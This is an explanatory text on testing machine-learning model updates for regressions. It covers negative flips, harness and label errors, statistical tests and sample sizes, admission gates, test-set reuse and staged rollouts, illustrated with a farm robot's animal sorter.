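Their *margin-preserving training* gives every new category a bonus, *k*, while the network trains. For an image whose correct category is *y*, the training loss is

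loss = −log [e^(z_y + Δ_y) ÷ Σ e^(z_i + Δ_i)]

Here z_i is the network's score for category *i*, and Δ_i is a bonus of *k* for a new category and 0 for an old one. The sum runs over all categories. Suppose "dog" is an old category, "cow" is a new one, and *k* = 4. If a dog picture scores 5 for "dog" and 2 for "cow", the bonus raises "cow" to 6, so the loss treats "cow" as the leading answer. Training then pushes the scores apart until "dog" leads by more than 4 without the bonus. The robot uses the scores without the bonus, so the old animals keep a wide margin over the new ones.

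The bonus also helps the network name cow pictures during training, so the network can name them correctly then even if it has learned cows poorly. Ricci and colleagues compensate by using focal distillation from two networks at once. One is the old version, which guides the answers for old categories. The other is a reference network trained in the ordinary way on all categories, which guides the answers for new categories too.

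The method was tested on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with the number of categories doubled each time. One variant of the method measures the distance between networks by their probabilities, and the other by their raw scores.

| Training method | CIFAR-100: negative flip rate | CIFAR-100: overall error | ImageNet: negative flip rate | ImageNet: overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 14.04% | 39.12% | 9.15% | 32.88% |
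| ELODI | 10.56% | 38.45% | 7.61% | 32.13% |
| Margin-preserving, probabilities | 9.26% | 38.55% | 6.09% | 32.76% |
| Margin-preserving, raw scores | 9.26% | 38.61% | 6.02% | 34.12% |

Both variants had fewer negative flips than the alternatives, but ELODI had a slightly lower overall error, and the raw-score variant was less accurate on ImageNet than no treatment. The method also requires training the extra reference network and choosing *k*. Ricci and colleagues used 4 for CIFAR-100 and 1.5 for ImageNet, but compared a range of values only on CIFAR-100 because doing so on ImageNet would have taken too much computation.

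In these experiments the new networks trained on old and new categories together, so their flips are not the catastrophic forgetting that follows from training on cows alone. A farm that mixes its old dog pictures into every round of training should still expect the updated network to misclassify some dogs that the old one recognized, so it still needs the stored test.

### When the harness changes the result

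A score depends on the test harness as well as the model. Huo and colleagues repaired the scoring fault in their video tests and also examined a larger, deliberate revision of the harness, using a protocol they call TetraState.

Each of the 506 tests is a pair of clips, one showing a physically possible event and the other an impossible one, such as a solid object passing through a barrier. The model has to score the possible clip as more plausible. TetraState runs each pair under four settings, which for this model differ in how much of the video it uses as context, and labels the test by how many of the four answers are right. Four and three right answers are separate grades of pass, one and none are separate grades of fail, and two is inconclusive.

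The revision changed how the harness combined the model's errors over a clip, but not the model's weights or the videos. Huo and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, even though the number of pairs judged correctly fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose because the calculation leaves out inconclusive tests, and the number of tests with a clear result dropped from 470 to 442. Of the 506 tests, 214 changed label, 114 for the worse and 100 for the better.

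A gate based on accuracy alone would have accepted this revision too. Counting negative flips in the majority answer would have missed 43 of the 114 regressions, such as those where the number of right answers fell from four to three. Huo and colleagues chose their two examples after the fact, from a single video model, so the results illustrate the problem but don't show how often TetraState would catch it.

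Other harnesses have produced much larger errors. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that two filters from the same harness, applied to one set of answers to 1,000 arithmetic problems, gave accuracies of 23.2% (strict) and 56.6% (flexible). The strict filter had rejected many correct answers because the model wrote a dollar sign before the number. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores lose their validity, describes a mismatch between two programs that caused every failed script to be recorded as a success. The usual software tests missed the fault, and only a detailed examination of the database revealed it.

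Such faults are hard to notice because the harness keeps running and returns a believable score. In *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 57 harnesses and found that only 8.8% could alert users when scores fell between runs, and 22.8% reported how uncertain a score was.

For these reasons, the harness and the model need a shared version number. Huo and colleagues use one identifier for the model, input preparation, settings and scoring code. Changing any of these creates a new version, and their program will not combine results from different versions.

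The old sorter needs to be run again when the test harness changes, just as it does when the test set changes. The old sorter might have scored 380 out of 400 under the old harness and 371 under the new one, while the new sorter scores 369 under the new harness. The harness change then accounts for nine of the eleven pictures lost between 380 and 369, and the update accounts for two.

Those nine may still matter. If the revision changed only the scoring, the robot will behave as before. But if it changed how the program crops or resizes pictures, and the robot uses the same code, the old sorter has become worse in service too.

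### When the label is wrong

A negative flip can also come from a mistake in the test set. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the ImageNet validation images. They found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect, a third of the images needed more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 categories. One image labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. If an old network answers "pier" and a new one answers "suspension bridge", scoring against the original label counts the improvement as a negative flip.

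So wrong labels are more than twice as common in this set as negative flips, which were estimated at 5.2% for two equally accurate networks. Most wrong labels will not cause a flip, since both versions may give the same answer. But when one does, the flip may not be a real loss, so a person should look at the flipped pictures before counting them as losses. The farm has the same problem with pictures that show two animals. If the stored label is "dog" and the new sorter names the cat beside it, the planner may have lost something important, but the sorter hasn't mistaken a dog for a cat.

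Programmers turn every failure into a new test, but doing this with images brings in wrong labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that image sets built from cases on which models failed contain more wrong labels, because a correct answer to a mislabelled image looks like a failure. Of the errors its annotator found, its two judges missed about a third in one group of images and almost all in another. Volkov and colleagues cite an earlier case study in which people reviewed images where their labels disagreed with a language model's. In about half of the cases, the reviewers accepted the model's answer or added it to their own. They conclude that people and models together label more reliably than either does alone.

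Corrected labels make a new test set, so the farm should use them to rescore the saved answers of both versions. It doesn't need to run the sorters again, because their answers have not changed.

### Making new cases from stored ones

Labelling examples takes work, but a program can generate more from existing ones. *Alteron* (Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad, 2026) describes a tool that does this for programs that classify text. The tool changes a labelled sentence in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer. For example, adding a space should leave the answer unchanged, while inserting "not" into a film review should often reverse it. Testers call such a rule a *metamorphic relation*. It serves as the test oracle for the changed sentence, so nobody has to label it by hand.

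Alteron has ten of these rules. It applies them to the labelled sentences and checks that each result is usable. For instance, a simulated typing error must not produce another real word. The tool pairs each accepted result with its original sentence, saves the pairs as a fixed set, and records the rejected ones. It then runs the old and new versions of the classifier on these pairs and keeps only those whose original sentence both versions classify correctly. For each rule, it compares how often the two versions also respond correctly to the changed sentence. If the new version's pass rate is lower than the old version's by more than a chosen threshold, the tool reports a regression. The rule's severity determines whether the regression blocks the release.

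In a pilot, Hossain and colleagues tested a text classifier after three updates: retraining, distillation into a smaller model, and rounding its weights. They used Alteron and found 16 regressions across nine combinations of data and rules, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. Distillation caused the most and rounding only one. All 16 came from general changes such as spacing, capital letters and typing errors, and none from task-specific rules.

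The clearest case involved a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Retraining raised its accuracy on the original sentences from 46% to 73%. But among the 7,513 examples that both the old and new versions classified correctly, the share that stayed correct when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%.

The farm could treat its pictures in the same way. A picture of a dog still shows a dog when it is mirrored or slightly darkened. The changes must be mild enough that the label stays true, since a crop may remove the animal and heavy darkening may hide it.

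This method cannot replace the count of negative flips. Suppose the new sorter fails on almost every stored picture of a dog. The comparison uses only originals that both versions get right, so it leaves those pictures out. The new sorter may still get the few remaining dogs right when their pictures are mirrored, and the pass rate will then look good. The farm should therefore count negative flips on the original pictures first.

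### What the stored pictures leave out

Transformed pictures are still variations on what the farm has already photographed. If every stored picture was taken at midday, the old and new sorters can agree on all of them but differ at dusk. Repeating the test won't reveal the difference. Someone has to take pictures at dusk, or at least record in the log that the test did not cover dusk.

Rare categories have little effect on the total. If 5 of 1,000 stored pictures show goats and the new version gets all of them wrong, that adds only half a percentage point to the negative flip rate. In Alnemari and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, the largest plain network averaged 53% accuracy on the five hardest categories, and the smallest averaged 10%. In a set of 100 equally common categories, a drop of that size in five of them would lower overall accuracy by only about 2 points, which gains elsewhere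 could easily offset. This is why the farm's check lists negative flips by animal. A rare animal that is dangerous to misname also needs more pictures than its share of the yard would suggest. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that testers can compile a set of critical cases instead of using an ordinary sample.

The world may also change after the pictures are taken. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, trained networks to classify American high-school portraits as male or female, using photographs from 1905 to 2013. Each network trained on all the portraits up to a certain year. The best networks correctly classified about 93% of unseen portraits from the latest period in their training data, but only about 79% of later portraits, as hairstyles, clothing and image quality changed. A test set from the training period would not have shown this 14-point drop.

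The most accurate networks also lost the most accuracy. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that these networks relied on details that were most useful in one period and changed soonest. A gate that compares two candidates on old images could therefore select the one that will lose accuracy faster.

To measure this, they tested each network on every period and set out the results in a grid. The farm could do the same with its sorters by adding a dated group of pictures each year and keeping the earlier groups unchanged. The results might look like this:

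| | Pictures from last year | Pictures from this year |
|---|---|---|
| Old sorter | 95% | 88% |
| New sorter | 90% | 93% |

Each column uses the same pictures, so the fall from 95% to 90% comes from the sorter, which has lost some of what it could do last year. Each row uses the same sorter, so the old version's fall from 95% to 88% comes from the pictures. The yard may have changed, or this year's pictures may be harder. If the two groups of pictures were the same size, a single score on the mixed pictures would be 91.5% for both versions.

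## How many test cases are enough?

In the example with 1,000 images, the new version corrected 40 of the old version's mistakes and made 30 new ones. If the update had no real effect on accuracy, each changed result would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. Seventy coin tosses rarely split exactly 35 to 35, so the engineer needs to know whether 40 to 30 is uneven enough to be evidence of a real effect.

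### Comparing two versions on the same pictures

Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results like these in 1947. It uses only the pictures that one version got right and the other got wrong:

statistic = (positive flips − negative flips)² ÷ (positive flips + negative flips)

Positive flips are old mistakes that the new version corrects. Here the result is (40 − 30)² ÷ 70, or 1.43. Two equally accurate versions would exceed 3.84, the usual threshold, only about 5% of the time. In the exact coin-toss calculation, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 happens by chance about 28% of the time. Neither result gives the engineer good evidence that the new version is more accurate.

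The two versions may still differ in accuracy, since the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.6 percentage points to a gain of about 2.6. The 30 negative flips could also still be harmful.

The same net gain of ten pictures can be strong or weak evidence. Ten corrections with no new mistakes would give a statistic of 10, well above the threshold, but 90 corrections with 80 new mistakes would give only 0.59.

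*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts McNemar's test to language models that engineers have compressed or moved to other hardware. This version tests only whether a model got worse. It calculates the probability that chance alone would produce at least as many negative flips as were observed, and flags the model if that probability is below a chosen limit, such as 5%.

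The farm's sorter had 16 negative flips and 14 positive ones. That total is no cause for alarm, because chance would produce 16 or more negative flips out of 30 about 43% of the time. But 15 of the 16 negative flips were dogs. If only three of the positive flips were dogs, the result for dogs should raise an alarm, because chance would produce 15 or more negative flips out of 18 only about 0.4% of the time.

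If the farm tests each of 20 animals separately with a 5% limit on false alarms, a harmless update would cause about one false alarm per check. Kübler and colleagues' *max drop* test allows for this by finding the task with the most significant drop and comparing it with simulations of how large the biggest drop would be by chance. In their simulations, this test worked best when an update damaged a single task, while pooling all the cases worked best when the damage was spread out. The farm could run both tests, with a stricter limit for each.

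They also tried the method on real models, using 25,282 questions for most of them. Rerunning one model, or serving it with different software or hardware, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers between right and wrong, and the tests correctly raised no alarm. Two compressed versions of that model flipped 8.7% and 9.0% of answers. The first was as accurate as the original, but the second was 0.79 points less accurate, and the tests flagged only the second. A gate that only limited the number of flips would have treated the two versions alike.

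Kübler and colleagues also give a formula for the chance of detecting a real drop. Rearranged, it shows roughly how many cases a test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

cases needed ≈ 6.2 × share of results that flip ÷ (drop in accuracy)²

With 7% of results flipping in one direction or the other, as in the 1,000-image example, the formula gives these numbers:

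| Drop in accuracy | Pictures needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | about 170 |
| 2 points | about 1,100 |
| 1 point | about 4,300 |
| 0.5 points | about 17,300 |

Detecting a drop half as large takes four times as many pictures. The farm's 400 pictures would reliably reveal only drops of about 3.4 points or more. If only 2% of results flipped, about 1,200 pictures would be enough to detect a one-point drop, because there would be less random change to hide it.

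Kübler and colleagues recommend removing cases that are unlikely to flip, since unchanged results add nothing to the comparison. They ran one model ten times with some randomness in its answers and found that 5,604 of 12,032 questions never changed between right and wrong. Removing those would nearly halve the set while keeping more than 85% of the flips that two compressed versions caused. This makes sense for compression, which usually changes a model only slightly, but it would be risky for the farm, because training on cows can make the sorter get even the easiest dogs wrong.

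### Failures too rare to appear

Some mistakes are dangerous even if they happen very rarely, for example if the sorter reports an empty path when an animal is standing on it. If this happens with probability *p* on each picture, the chance of not seeing it in *n* independent pictures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate after a test with no failures:

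upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

After 1,000 pictures without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the number of trials without a failure needed for other bounds: 29 for 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

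A failure that happens once in 10,000 pictures has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 pictures. The farm would need to test about 30,000 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A robot that sorts 10,000 pictures a day would make this mistake about once a day.

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, a 2026 study of how AI models behave when a tool fails very rarely, shows how an empty result can mislead researchers. The tool never failed in the 90 sets of 50 trials at the three lowest failure rates, which were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. With so few trials, each set had at least a 95% chance of containing no failures. Researchers therefore could not learn from these sets how the models would respond to a failure.

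Splitting the pictures by animal makes the bounds much weaker. If only five of the 1,000 pictures show goats and the sorter gets all five right, the 95% upper bound on its error rate for goats is 45%. Making many such claims at once also raises the chance that at least one is wrong. If the sorter made no errors on 1,000 pictures of each of 20 animals, each separate bound of 0.3% would have a 5% risk of being wrong. For all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, the farm would have to raise each to about 0.6%. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) deals with bounding many unobserved failures together, a problem that also arises in medicine and reliability engineering.

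A clean result is still worth something. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that 520 prompts with no harmful answers shift the odds toward a harm rate of 0.5% rather than 1% by a factor of about 14, but toward 0.05% rather than 0.1% by a factor of only about 1.3.

More discriminating tests can help when adding cases would be too expensive. In an illustration by Kaur, one procedure elicits harm 90% of the time from an unsafe model and 10% of the time from a safe one. If a single attempt elicits no harm, that is as strong evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless responses to ordinary prompts, where the unsafe model's rate of harm is 0.1% and the safe model's is 0.05%. The farm could photograph dark dogs in deep shadow, where the sorter is most likely to miss them. A few such pictures can expose a weakness, but the share the sorter gets wrong does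 not measure its failure rate in the yard.

### Accept, reject or defer

An admission gate has to use these uncertain measurements to decide whether to accept an update. Ma and Wu's *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) studies a gate for robots that learn one task after another. For each proposed update, the gate runs the new and old versions on fresh pairs of trials. A pair scores +1 if only the new version succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 if both have the same result. The average score estimates how much better or worse the new version is at the task being tested.

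In their example, the new version must improve by at least 5 percentage points on the current task and lose no more than 5 points on any earlier one. The gate calculates a range for each true difference, wide enough to allow for chance. It accepts the update if every range lies wholly on the acceptable side of its limit, and rejects it if any range lies wholly on the wrong side. Otherwise, it defers. For an earlier task, the possible results look like this:

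| Range for the true change | Decision for this task |
|---|---|
| −3 to +2 points | Meets the requirement |
| −9 to +4 points | Defer |
| −20 to −8 points | Reject |

The gate also defers if it lacks the resources to run all the required trials. If it couldn't defer, it would have to treat a shortage of evidence as proof of success or failure.

The number of trials needed depends heavily on how the gate calculates the range. One standard method, *Hoeffding's inequality*, uses only the fact that each pair must score between −1 and +1, so it allows for swings between these extremes even if every pair so far has scored 0. For a first update with three comparisons and a 5% overall risk of error, it needs 4,229 pairs per comparison before the gate can accept that an unchanged skill has not dropped by more than 5 points. Each pair needs two trial runs, so the total is 25,374, which exceeds the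 study's largest budget of 20,000.

The alternative counts the +1s and −1s separately and puts an exact *binomial* bound on how common each could be. If neither has occurred, this is the same calculation as for rare failures, but with a stricter confidence level because the gate makes several comparisons. It requires

0.95^*n* ≤ 0.0025

and the smallest *n* that satisfies this is 117. The three comparisons together then take 702 runs instead of 25,374.

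The figure of 117 is a best case. One −1 among the 117 pairs, with no +1s, would move the lower end of the range to about −6.8 points, and the gate would defer. The gate needs many more pairs when the versions often disagree, and it may also need many more to prove a gain on the new task. The requirement also grows with the number of protected tasks and update attempts, because the gate must divide its 5% risk among more comparisons. With ten comparisons on the eighth attempt, the best case rises from 117 to 222 pairs.

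Ma and Wu tested several gates in a simple simulation in which a robot had to move an object a set distance with one push. The ten tasks differed in how easily the object moved. The robot began with two tasks and was then given the other eight one at a time. For each new task, it produced four candidate updates. Two trained on the new task alone, one also used stored examples of earlier tasks (*replay*), and one changed only a setting specific to the new task. Ma and Wu repeated the sequence with 32 random seeds, giving 256 rounds of updating.

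Every gate first evaluated the same sequence of candidates. With 2,000 trial runs per round, the paired binomial gate accepted an update in 81 of the 256 rounds. With 20,000 runs, it accepted 229. The Hoeffding gate accepted none in either case. A third gate, whose bound accounts for how much the scores vary, accepted none with 2,000 runs and 195 with 20,000. None of the accepted updates broke the requirements.

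They then let each gate's decisions affect what the robot learned next. The table gives the results with a budget of 2,000 runs per round. A missed opportunity is a round in which at least one candidate met every requirement but the robot adopted none that did.

| Method | Updates adopted | Opportunities missed | Final success, all ten tasks | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
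| Train on the new task only, no gate | 100% | 99.4% | 28.1% | 79.9 points |
| Train with replay, no gate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| Hoeffding gate | 0% | 100% | 31.4% | 0 points |
| Paired binomial gate | 37.1% | 60.4% | 59.6% | 0 points |

The Hoeffding gate blocked all learning, so no forgetting occurred. The paired gate also caused no forgetting, but it missed 60.4% of the useful opportunities. Replay with no gate learned all ten tasks. In 5.9% of its updates, the new task improved too little to meet the requirements, but no update broke them by losing an old skill.

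The paired gate's misses came more from its limited test budget than from bad candidates. By Ma and Wu's formula, a robot that had already accepted three updates needed at least 185 pairs per comparison for the next one, even if no old skill had changed. Its budget of 2,000 runs allowed only 166. The gate accepted 95 updates over the 32 sequences, or almost three per sequence. A farm that adds animals to its sorter could meet the same limit, with a test budget large enough for the first few updates but too small for later ones.

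The choice of reference version matters too. If a robot's success on a task goes from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%, a comparison with the first version shows a loss of only 4 points. The gate would allow that loss even though the robot has forgotten nearly everything it learned. Ma and Wu therefore replace a task's reference with a newly accepted version if the measured range shows that the new version is at least as good. The farm likewise cannot use the factory version as its only long-term reference.

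This simulation is too simple to show how well the gates would work on real robots. It had no camera, no realistic contact between objects and no sequence of actions to plan, and the robot was always told which task it faced. One of the four candidates was also guaranteed not to change old skills, which kept disagreements rare and favoured the paired gate. A large model that uses the same weights for many tasks might change far more of its old behaviour. Replay's perfect score may also reflect how easy the tasks were. The study does show that a gate can accept no harmful updates and still be poor, so engineers should also count the good updates it rejects.

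### How a test set wears out

Ma and Wu use fresh trials for every decision, but a built-in test usually reuses the same pictures. Reusing them is safe if nobody changes the sorter in response to the results. If an engineer keeps trying new settings until the score rises, some of the rise will come from settings that happen to suit those pictures, even if the sorter never trains on them.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses pure noise to show that a classifier's test score can be far too high if the test set was also used to choose its features. The experiment had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst picked features that seemed related to the label in both sets, then built a classifier from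 the 500 strongest. It scored over 63% on the test set but did no better than guessing on new data.

Under their remedy, *Thresholdout*, the analyst can query the test set only through an algorithm that compares a classifier's average score on the training data with its average on the test data. If the two are close (within about 4 points in the experiment), the algorithm returns only the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the test set. Otherwise, it returns the test score with random noise added. After a set number of such differences, it stops answering. In the noise experiment, this prevented the false 63% score. Dwork and colleagues prove that the method can answer a very large number of questions as long as few of them reveal a difference.

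Even a bare "pass" or "fail" gives something away. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, describe a system that tests each new version of a model automatically. They worked out how many labelled cases it needs to measure accuracy to within one percentage point, with a 0.01% risk of error:

| Use of the test set | Labelled cases needed |
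|---|---|
| One version | about 46,000 |
| 32 versions, results hidden from the developer | about 63,000 |
| 32 versions, developer sees each pass or fail | about 157,000 |

If the developer sees none of the verdicts, the test has to be reliable for 32 versions. If the developer sees each verdict and reacts to it, there are 2<sup>32</sup> possible histories of passes and failures, and the test has to be reliable for every version they could lead to. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of histories, so it rises to 157,000 rather than into the billions.

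The engineer needs far fewer cases if a larger error is acceptable. With a margin of five points instead of one, 32 visible verdicts need only 6,279 cases. The system also alerts its users when a test set has reached its planned number of uses. They then supply a new set, and the developer can use the old one to improve the model. Another option is to replace the test set as soon as a version passes. Until then the developer has seen only failures, so few histories of results are possible, and the set can be as small as it would be if the results were hidden.

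Renggli and colleagues save the most labels by having people label only the cases where the old and new versions disagree. If both versions give a picture the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the picture cannot affect the difference in their accuracy. If they disagree on no more than 10% of cases, about 2,200 labels are enough to measure that difference for one update to within a percentage point. The farm could run both sorters on thousands of unlabelled pictures from the yard and ask someone to label just the disagreements. This would not measure the sorter's overall accuracy, because the mistakes both versions share would remain unlabelled.

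In a trial with eight successive models from a competition to classify emotions in text, a standard calculation required 44,268 test cases, but the *ease.ml/ci* method could work with the 5,509 that the organisers had released. A follow-up system, *ease.ml/meter* (2019), warns developers when a model has begun to overfit a test set they keep reusing. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) gives the simpler rule of using a test set only once or hiding its results from the developer completely.

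Programmers' habit of fixing whatever fails a test is therefore a problem for learned components. If the farm adds the 15 lost dogs to the training data, the sorter will probably name those 15 correctly next time, but the result will no longer show how well it names other dogs. The farm can keep the 15 pictures to check that the sorter still gets them right, but it needs new pictures to estimate the error rate.

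### Which cases to check first

Sometimes even the disagreements are too many to label. *RiskBlend* gives the example of a hospital that retrains a model to predict which patients will need readmission. Running the model on thousands of records is easy, but a doctor may need 10 to 15 minutes to check each prediction. *RiskBlend* ranks the cases so that the doctor sees the most likely negative flips first.

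It combines four signs of risk:

- how close a case is to known negative flips in a separate labelled set
- how much the predicted probability has changed
- whether the prediction has crossed, or moved near, the boundary between the two answers
- how much the most similar training examples have changed

The program weights each sign by how well that sign alone finds negative flips in the labelled set, then ranks the unlabelled cases by their combined score.

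The study measures a ranking by the *average percentage of faults detected* (APFD), which is higher when faults appear earlier. With ten cases and two faults, a ranking that puts the faults first and third scores 0.85. A random order averages about 0.5.

The researchers tested RiskBlend on four tabular datasets on bank customers, incomes, hospital patients and credit cards. They used five kinds of classifier and four kinds of update, and repeated each of the 80 combinations with 15 random seeds. RiskBlend had the highest average score in all 80, with means between 0.86 and 0.96 on the four datasets. Its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.003 to 0.317.

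Those comparisons don't include the simple method of first checking all the cases where the two versions disagree, in random order. Negative flips can occur only in those cases, so if the versions disagreed on 8% of cases, this method would score about 0.96. Of the four competing methods tested, three ranked cases using only the new version, and the fourth was random. The study's own breakdown also suggests that much of its method's score comes from the disagreements. Removing the boundary sign lowered the score most on every dataset, while removing the change in probability slightly improved it.

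RiskBlend has not been tested on images, and it becomes less effective when negative flips are very rare. On average, between 3.6% and 14% of the cases in its datasets were negative flips, a far higher rate than that of a dangerous mistake that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

A ranked list also cannot show how common a failure is. If 20 of the 100 riskiest pictures are negative flips, the rate in the yard is probably well below 20%. If the farm has time to label 200 pictures, it might choose 100 by risk to find faults and 100 at random to estimate the rate. It should report the two results separately.

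### Do the test pictures match the yard?

All of these calculations assume that the test cases are independent and come from the same situations as real use, so adding more cases does not make up for an unrepresentative test set. *R-BED* states this assumption for its numbers of clean trials, and Kaur lists representative inputs among the basic requirements of a safety evaluation.

A thousand pictures may contain much less information than a thousand independent cases. If they show 20 dogs, photographed 50 times each, and the sorter's mistakes depend mainly on the dog, the set has only about 20 independent cases. If the sorter makes no mistakes on the set, the upper bound on its error rate is then about 14%, compared with 0.3% for a thousand independent cases.

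Artificial test cases can all share the same error. Ma and Wu used a simplified model of an object's motion to search for the best way to push it. When the model left out a curve in the true motion, the chosen push seemed to succeed about 41 percentage points more often than it really did. Drawing new cases from the model for every attempt did not help, because the new cases had the same error. When the model was accurate, the gap was less than half a percentage point.

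Renggli and colleagues note that their system, which tests many versions on one fixed set, cannot detect a later change in conditions. The bounds for rare failures have the same limitation. If the farm took all 1,000 of its clean pictures by day, the bound of 0.3% applies only to daytime pictures. A robot that takes 30% of its pictures at dusk could still fail on all of the dusk pictures.

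## What should happen once the results are in?

Suppose the farm's new sorter has passed its tests on daytime pictures, but nobody has tested it at dusk. Installing it on every robot would be risky, and throwing it away might waste an improvement. The farm could wait until someone has taken dusk pictures to test it on, or use it only by day. It could also install the new sorter on one robot out of ten and watch that robot before updating the rest. Software engineers call this a *canary release*, after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas.

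Some faults appear only after a new version goes into service, so the farm also needs a way to undo the change and a way to keep the animals safe in the meantime. Its options are:

| Decision | What runs in the yard | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The new sorter | The tests rule out any loss the farm cannot tolerate |
| Reject | The old sorter | The tests show such a loss |
| Defer | The old sorter | The evidence could go either way |
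| Release to a few | The new sorter on one robot | The stored tests look good but may not match the yard |
| Roll back | The old sorter again | A loss appears after installation |
| Fall back | A simple controller that keeps its distance or stops | The danger is too close to wait for a diagnosis |

Deferring the new sorter can do harm if the old one still mistakes cows for dogs. A canary release can also do harm, because it tests the new sorter on live animals. If each robot makes a dangerous mistake about once a day, one robot would make about three in three days, and ten robots would make about thirty. Starting with one robot therefore prevents most of the harm, but only if someone notices the mistake before the other robots get the new sorter.

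### When a gate is worth having

A strict gate keeps out good updates along with bad ones, and a loose gate lets both through. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning*, give a condition for when the balance is favourable. On average, the updates that a gate accepts do more good than harm exactly when

παG > (1 − π)βL

Here π is the share of proposed updates that are improvements, G is their average gain, and L is the average loss from the others. The gate accepts a share α of the improvements and a share β of the harmful updates.

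Suppose 30% of the farm's training runs improve the sorter, by 2 points of accuracy on average, and the other 70% make it worse by 3 points. The gate accepts 80% of the improvements. The expected effect of each proposed update then depends on how many harmful ones get through:

| Gate | Gain | Loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0.60 | 2.10 | −1.50 |
| Accepts 30% of harmful updates (β = 0.3) | 0.48 | 0.63 | −0.15 |
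| Accepts 10% of harmful updates (β = 0.1) | 0.48 | 0.21 | +0.27 |
| Accepts nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β at 0.3, the gate stops 70% of the harmful updates, but the farm would still do better never to update. The break-even point is a β of about 0.23. More reliable training would also make updating worthwhile. If half of all updates were improvements, the gate with β at 0.3 would bring a gain of 0.80 and a loss of 0.45.

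The result also depends on how bad the farm considers each mistake. If it counts a lost dog as much worse than a misnamed cat, so that the average harmful update does 10 points of damage instead of 3, even the gate with β at 0.1 does more harm (0.70) than good (0.48).

A second test helps only if it catches faults that the first misses. Suppose the farm accepts an update only if it passes both tests, and each test alone lets through 30% of the harmful updates. If the tests miss faults independently, only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of the harmful updates pass both. The expected loss falls from 0.63 to 0.19, and the balance becomes positive. If both tests miss the same faults, 30% of the harmful updates still pass and the loss stays at 0.63.

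The second test may even make matters worse by rejecting good updates. If it rejected a fifth of the good updates that passed the first test, the gain would fall from 0.48 to 0.38, and the balance would drop from −0.15 to −0.25. Two hundred more pictures of dogs at midday would probably miss the same faults as the first two hundred. Pictures taken at dusk, or a supervised drive past a real dog, would be more likely to reveal new ones.

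Cheng and colleagues tried their gate on a language-model agent that repairs faulty programs. The model's weights never change, and the agent learns by rewriting a short note of instructions to itself. The gate compares the repairs the agent makes using the old note with those it makes using the new one. This comparison covers the kind of fault that prompted the new note and the kinds the agent has met before, but it cannot cover kinds that have not come up yet.

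Because of that gap, the agent averaged 0.713 when it used each accepted note for every kind of fault, below the 0.775 of an agent that never updated. With the same notes and gate decisions, it averaged 0.816 when it used each note only for the kind of fault that had prompted it. The farm could likewise accept a new sorter only for the cow barn, where it has tested the sorter. This works only if the robot can tell where it is. In the experiment, the agent received a label identifying the kind of fault it faced.

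### When no update beats the old version

If none of the proposed updates is an improvement, the best possible gate rejects them all. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) came close to this case in *ContinualDrive* with two learned driving planners, programs that choose a car's path. They trained each planner further on recordings of real traffic, one group of scenarios at a time, and compared the result with the starting version, which stood for the one in service. The main study had 24 runs, covering four training methods, two random seeds and a reversed order of the groups.

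The planners were scored in two ways. An *open-loop* test compares the planned path with the one the human driver took in the recording. A *closed-loop* test has the planner drive a simulated car for 20 seconds, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. On the closed-loop tests, none of the 24 updated planners was measurably better than the version it would have replaced.

On the open-loop test, 6 of the 12 updated versions of one planner, PlanTF, scored better than the original, but all 12 scored worse on every closed-loop measure. Li and colleagues calculated that two gates based on slightly different open-loop errors would each have approved six updates, for a total of seven different updates. All seven drove worse in simulation, three of them by more than chance could easily explain.

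Li and colleagues recommend basing the decision on the closed-loop test and using the open-loop test to detect a complete collapse. Having the farm's sorter name stored pictures is an open-loop test. The farm could run it first because it takes little effort, then have the robot drive a course past model animals before making the final decision.

The choice of reference version mattered here too, as it did in Ma and Wu's simulation. A common measure of forgetting compares the final score on each group with the score just after the planner learned that group. By this measure, PlanTF showed no detectable loss in closed-loop driving, but compared with the original version, it had lost about 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the damage occurred before the planner finished learning each group, so this measure did not count it.

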